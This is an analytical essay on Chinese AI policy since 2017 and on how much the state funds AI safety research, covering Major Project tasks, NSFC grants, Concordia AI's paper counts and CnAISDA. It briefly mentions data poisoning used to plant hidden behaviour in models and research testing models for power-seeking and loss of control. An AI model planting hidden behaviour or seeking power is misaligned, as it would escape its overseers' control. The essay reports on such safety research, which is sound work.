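Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods. From 2017 to early 2020, MOST led a push for investment with little regulation. From 2020 to late 2022, the government cracked down on technology companies. It stopped the finance company Ant Group from going public and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. The internet regulator also overtook MOST as the main force in AI policy. After ChatGPT's release, the government relaxed its approach to help companies catch up. A fourth period began in early 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model restored the leadership's confidence while the economy remained weak.

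Investment and results after the 2017 plan give only limited evidence that it drove progress. Chinese companies' share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. But the plan came out in July 2017, so it can't explain the whole rise, and one year's share can depend on a few large deals. ChatGPT's release five years later showed that China had fallen behind in language models, despite heavy investment.

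DeepSeek is even harder to credit to the plan. It grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Singer and Sheehan describe China's leaders as "seemingly surprised" by their developers' success. Close state attention came afterwards, when provincial authorities reportedly began to screen investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. The companies-first reading fits DeepSeek much better than the other readings do.

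However, the fact that good models followed a period of light regulation doesn't show that light regulation produced them. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing loosens control when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. If so, policy is partly a result of progress. The government had also kept many Western competitors out of the Chinese market for years, which helped the companies that later paid for large models.

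Facial recognition is the clearest example of the state helping an AI industry to grow. By the early 2020s, Chinese companies such as SenseTime and Megvii dominated the world market, and the government was deploying surveillance systems widely at home. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State*, the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested whether the two were connected. They compared companies before and after they won police contracts. Contracts with police forces that had many cameras gave companies much more video for training their software. Companies that won these contracts went on to develop substantially more commercial software than those that won contracts with forces that had few cameras.

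The comparison is useful because both groups won government business, so the difference between them is unlikely to come just from having the state as a customer. It is evidence that the state contributed through purchasing and access to data. But it covers only one industry, and police video is of little use for training a language model. It also doesn't show whether the police bought the software because of the national plan.

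### What the 2026 plan adds

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026–2030, mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics in DigiChina's forum. Paul Triolo writes there that AI has become the "organizing logic" of a wider industrial programme, with AI Plus at its centre. The plan covers computing clusters, shared data and government purchases of computing services. It is a serious commitment and far broader than the Major Project.

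This planning is not much like central direction of research, though. Triolo says five-year plans became high-level guidance long ago. Ben Murphy, who manages CSET's translations, points out that this one gives leading companies more freedom to choose technical routes and partners in state-funded projects. He thinks the reason is that Chinese research breakthroughs come disproportionately from state universities and institutes, which have long tended to have poor links to the businesses that could use the results.

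Colvin and colleagues found that universities or government institutes led all but two of the projects in the Major Project's 2018 round. By 2022, the Ministry of Science and Technology required companies to lead the tasks on steelmaking, container ports and factory inspection. This is a modest change in the direction Murphy describes.

The new plan also gives only limited support to Johnson's view that AGI has become central to Beijing's strategy. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the forum, notes that the plan encourages researchers to explore paths towards "general-purpose AI" (通用人工智能), while the government's 2026 work report does not mention it. She reads this as a sign that the leadership has a long-term interest in the technology but does not want it to dominate AI development.

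Sun's account is the most useful for choosing between the readings. In his view, the state changes costs and rewards so that firms profit from doing what it wants, often before any rule requires it, rather than telling them which models to build. Local governments still respond to the central government's signal in their own way. Singer and Sheehan cite Liaoning province's goal of a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. This is close to Sheehan's earlier account, except that the financial incentives are stronger than in 2017.

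As of late 2026, the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models. All three readings fit that result. The state made AI a priority, local governments spent heavily, and private companies built most of the leading models.

### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the 2017 plan. The plan applied to the whole country at once, so there are no unaffected provinces to compare with the rest. Comparing China with other countries doesn't isolate the plan's effect either, because China also differs in market size, supply of engineers and access to chips.

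The effect of the grants would be easier to measure. Several teams reach the final round for each project, so some lose narrowly. A researcher with the scores could compare the later papers, products and careers of narrow losers with those of narrow winners. But the scores aren't public, and Colvin and colleagues found that the 2018 award notice did not give the size of each grant.

A programme of this size could still have mattered by supporting and training researchers, an effect that spending totals would not measure. It included a machine-learning task for younger researchers in 2020, and the 2022 call offered up to eight grants of at most 5 million yuan each to young scientists working on more general AI, new chips and other interdisciplinary problems. Such a grant can keep a small laboratory running for several years, and its students may then join companies that never received money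 from the programme.

The grants may also signal that a team has passed a national review, which could make it easier to recruit or to get money from a province. Most teams need outside money because of the matching rule. This effect is plausible and would fit Sheehan's reading, but some winners would surely have found the money anyway, and matching funds that a university or company moves from another project don't increase total funding.

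## Does the state programme pay for AI safety research?

The Major Project pays for research on AI *anquan* (safety or security). In 2020 and 2021, this research aimed to make machine-learning systems reliable and hard to attack. Neither year's guidelines included a task on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend) or on the risk that people lose control of a very capable system. Chinese researchers study both subjects, mostly at universities and state-backed laboratories, so the state probably pays for a good deal of this work without having planned it.

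### The safety tasks in the guidelines

Task 2.1 of the 2020 guidelines from the Ministry of Science and Technology (科技部) is titled "AI *anquan* theory and verification platform". A large part of it is formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a system stays within stated limits. For an image classifier, a researcher might take one photograph, define the small changes an attacker could make to its pixels, and prove that none of them alters the label. Ordinary testing can only try some of those changes.

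The task covers testing too, with methods from software engineering. In differential testing, for example, the tester gives several systems the same input and looks for disagreements. Teams also had to train models that resist malicious inputs. By the end they had to:

- formally verify at least three common types of deep-learning model, with a million or more parameters, and one common development framework;
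- test the defences and performance of networks with around 100 million parameters or more, in close to real time;
- support at least three kinds of hardware;
- produce at least three automated techniques for attack and defence;
- build a platform where teams can attack and defend AI systems in simulated contests.

GPT-3 had 175,000 times as many parameters as the verification target, but the target was probably still respectable because proofs get much harder as networks grow. Size is one obstacle to using this method on frontier models. Another is that a proof needs an exact statement of what the system must not do, and nobody has defined "don't deceive the user" as exactly as "don't change the label".

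The nearest equivalent to AI safety research in the Ministry of Science and Technology's (科技部) 2021 guidelines is task 2.6, on machine learning with private data. Teams had to build a system that let many devices or organisations train a model together without handing over their raw data, and it had to work across a million devices. One method is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that stays encrypted. Another is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record was used.

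Task 2.6, which is about privacy, also covers defences against adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in the training data. Poisoning takes up only part of one clause, but it also matters for frontier models because an attacker could use it to plant hidden behaviour.

Some safety work also appears under other headings. In the 2020 task on cars that share control with a driver, teams had to measure how the car divides control in an emergency and how quickly it works out a fail-safe response. The drone-swarm task required at least three safety tests. A 2021 theory task on cause and effect aimed to make models safer, more robust and easier to explain. Engineers would call all of this safety research, but it isn't about severe risks from the most capable models.

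### Why one task in 22 is not a share of the money

MOST published only a total for the 2020 budget, so the amount for safety is unknown. The tasks differ a lot in size, so it may differ from the $3.6 million (about 4.5%) that an equal split among the 22 tasks would give.

Counting projects gives a different answer. Task 2.1 could have one or two of a possible 60 projects, or 1.7% to 3.3%. That isn't a share of the money either, because a project under task 2.1 could include ten organisations and a theory project only two. It is also unclear what counts as AI safety research, since the driving and drone tasks include safety work. Based on the guidelines, the state probably spent millions of dollars on the 2020 task, not tens of millions.

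### Whether explainability counts

The separate NSFC programme on explainable and generalizable AI looks at first like a better candidate. Many safety researchers want to understand what happens inside a model, work they usually call interpretability, so that they can check for dangerous aims or knowledge that don't show in its answers. CSET's translator chose "explainable" for the Chinese term 可解释性, but notes that it can also mean "interpretable". Using "interpretable" would have made the programme sound closer to safety research without changing its content.

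The programme's stated aims have little to do with the dangers of AI. The National Natural Science Foundation of China's *Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2023) lists three problems: the basic principles of deep learning, new methods that are accurate and explainable without large amounts of labelled data, and uses in science. The 2025 guide lists the same three and presents poor explainability as a scientific weakness of deep learning, alongside poor robustness and dependence on data.

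Some of the 2025 topics could still help with safety. One covers the theory of how networks learn, including "grokking", where a network suddenly starts to handle new cases long after it has memorised its training data. Another covers large models, including how they reason in several steps and learn from examples in a prompt. Most of the other topics are less related to safety, including virtual cells, rare diseases, the design of metals, automated theorem proving, and the one topic with "explainable AI" in its title, which is about chemical reactions.

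NSFC planned to spend 48–60 million yuan on direct costs that year, or roughly a tenth of the Major Project's 2020 budget:

| Type of grant | Number | Yuan per project | Total (million yuan) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cultivation | about 15 | about 400,000 | 6 |
| Key support | about 6 | about 3 million | 18 |
| Integration | about 3 | 8–12 million | 24–36 |

Learning theory and large models are two of the five topics in the cheapest category. If NSFC spread that category's grants evenly across the five topics, these two would together get about 2.4 million yuan ($330,000). One of the large integration projects also includes a study of why training a model to predict the next word works so well, but the project's main purpose is to design a new kind of model.

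Counting the whole programme as safety research would therefore be wrong. The work on large models is basic science that both safety researchers and anyone who wants to build a stronger model could use. The 2025 guide contains no call for research on alignment or loss of control.

### The dispute over funding

Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, said in 2024 that China had made no major state investment in safety research. The state-funded NSFC had already offered grants on the safety of generative AI in December 2023, but Concordia presumably didn't consider them major. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) reported that Chinese experts were discussing minimum levels of funding for safety research at the time.

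Nick Corvino wrote in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 5 October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money", according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). He blamed a shortage of philanthropy and full-time jobs, and argued that the rules for nonprofits favour work inside established institutions. Companies that sell safety services can survive outside those institutions, but only if customers will pay.

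The law makes foreign help difficult. A foreign nonprofit has to register an office in China or file each temporary activity through a Chinese partner, and the money for a temporary activity must go through the partner's bank account. Chinese donors generally have money to give. EconoTimes cites an estimate that Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research. The estimate has no separate figure for AI safety, so it doesn't show whether Corvino's claim is correct.

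The main evidence on the other side is the number of papers. Concordia counts papers on the safety of frontier models, including AI models for science, if Chinese authors contributed substantially.

| Period | Frontier safety papers a month |
| --- | --- |
| Seven months from spring 2023 | 6 (average) |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 (average) |
| June 2025 | about 36 |
| April 2026 | 57 |

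The last two rows come from Concordia's July 2026 report, as reported by EconoTimes. They seem to be counts for single months, which can vary from month to month, but a nearly fourfold rise in two years is too large to be noise. Some of the rise must reflect the growth of AI research as a whole. The number of leading groups also rose, from 11 in 2024 to 28 in 2026. In 2024 a group qualified if one of its senior researchers had guided at least three such papers in about a year, which becomes easier as researchers publish more.

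None of this contradicts Corvino, because 20 of the 28 groups are at universities and he was writing about people outside such institutions. It is also compatible with Concordia's 2024 statement, because a professor can move a laboratory to another subject without a new state programme. Paper counts are a poor measure of funding, since a paper that tests existing models for bad behaviour can cost very little.

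### State-backed laboratories and CnAISDA

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the strongest evidence that state money reaches frontier safety research. It co-authored about one in ten of the papers in Concordia AI's 2026 count. In 2024 Concordia described over 200 test questions from the laboratory covering biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. The following year the laboratory published a risk-reduction strategy and its own evaluations of frontier risks, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says build on the best international practice. Concordia was the laboratory's partner, so it isn't a detached observer of the laboratory's work.

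The laboratory also has some influence over standards. *AI Safety in China #26* (2026), an issue of Concordia's newsletter, reports that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a new AI safety group at TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. At the group's first meeting in March 2026, Zhou called for anticipating frontier risks. The vice-chairs include officials from a police ministry research institute and from network security bodies, so the group probably interprets *anquan* broadly.

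The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also tests models, as does the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry. CAICT has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), Jeffrey Ding recalls comparing the benchmark with two other Chinese evaluations and finding it the "clear standout" for regular updates.

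Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that some of the tests these institutions run check for answers that harm China's national image, while others check for help with making dangerous chemicals. They thought the quality of the tests was sometimes unclear. A budget line for "safety evaluation" could pay for either kind, so even a published total wouldn't show how much went to frontier safety.

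All three institutions belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). Its founders launched it in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, and described it as China's version of an AI safety institute. Unlike the British and American institutes, which are government bodies that test models, CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China in international discussions. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua University. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models itself.

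CnAISDA's leaders say they have the government's support, which Singer and colleagues found credible, though the association's exact relationship with the government is unclear. It gives a platform to people who worry about catastrophic risks, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former diplomat Fu Ying. But Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to have a voice abroad. The association is good evidence that Chinese leaders want to take part in discussions of frontier risk, but it does little to show that they pay for research on it.

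### Whether planning explains the growth

The timing of the growth is evidence against state planning as its main cause. In Concordia's count, monthly output more than doubled from the first period to the second. The NSFC grants of December 2023 came partway through the second period, too late to have paid for much of that rise. Projects from the Major Project's 2020 and 2021 rounds were probably under way by then, but Concordia leaves out studies of smaller models and most work on data security, so a team could have met every target in task 2.1 without adding a paper to the count.

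Alignment was the most common subject in Concordia AI's 2024 count, although the 2020 and 2021 guidelines don't mention it. A group at Tianjin University tested models for power-seeking. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worked on using weaker models to correct stronger ones, which might help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. Interpretability, the subject closest to the NSFC programme, was one of the smallest categories, partly because much of that work uses models too small for Concordia to include.

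International influence explains this pattern better. Singer and colleagues trace Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. They say that Chinese participation in the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and in an international statement on extinction risk made the subject respectable. Some of the early work didn't depend on Chinese public money. The groups that Concordia AI identified as leading in 2024 included one at ByteDance and one at Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia.

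Regulation may have contributed too, since companies have to show that their models comply with state rules. But compliance mostly requires a different kind of work. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that leading Chinese AI companies generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own, while the authorities concentrate on political content and information security. Several people told Asia Society that American chip export limits make this worse by leaving companies less computing power for testing.

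The state's largest and least visible contribution is probably its general funding of universities. Most leading Chinese universities are public, so the state pays the salaries and much of the equipment costs of the 20 university groups, whatever their professors choose to study. State money therefore supports a large part of China's frontier safety research, although the published plans account for little of that research's growth.

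Someone could test this with fairly little work. Chinese scientists usually list their grants at the end of a paper, and Concordia published a database of the papers behind its 2024 report. Counting the papers that credit the Major Project or NSFC would give a first estimate. The count would overstate the effect of the grants, because laboratories often list every grant they hold, including ones that had little to do with the paper.

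### What the 2026 calls leave unknown

The guidelines from 2020 and 2021 may not reflect what the state funds now. The closest thing to a safety task on the open 2026 list is detecting false claims in the output of scientific models, which is about reliability. That list is probably only part of the programme, so research on controlling advanced AI could be elsewhere in it or in the unpublished 2025 tasks, but there is no evidence that it is.

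Official interest in AI safety has grown, though not steadily. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was drawing attention to loss of control and to the use of AI in biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Xi Jinping had attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time that July. A contributor to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* thought it still unclear whether signals like his speech would speed up technical safety research or only tighten regulation.

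New funding would be one of the clearest signs that the programme supports AI safety research, but it could be hard for outsiders to see. They could easily find an alignment task in an open call, but they might learn of a grant that officials arrange directly with a state laboratory only when the laboratory's researchers publish and name their funder.
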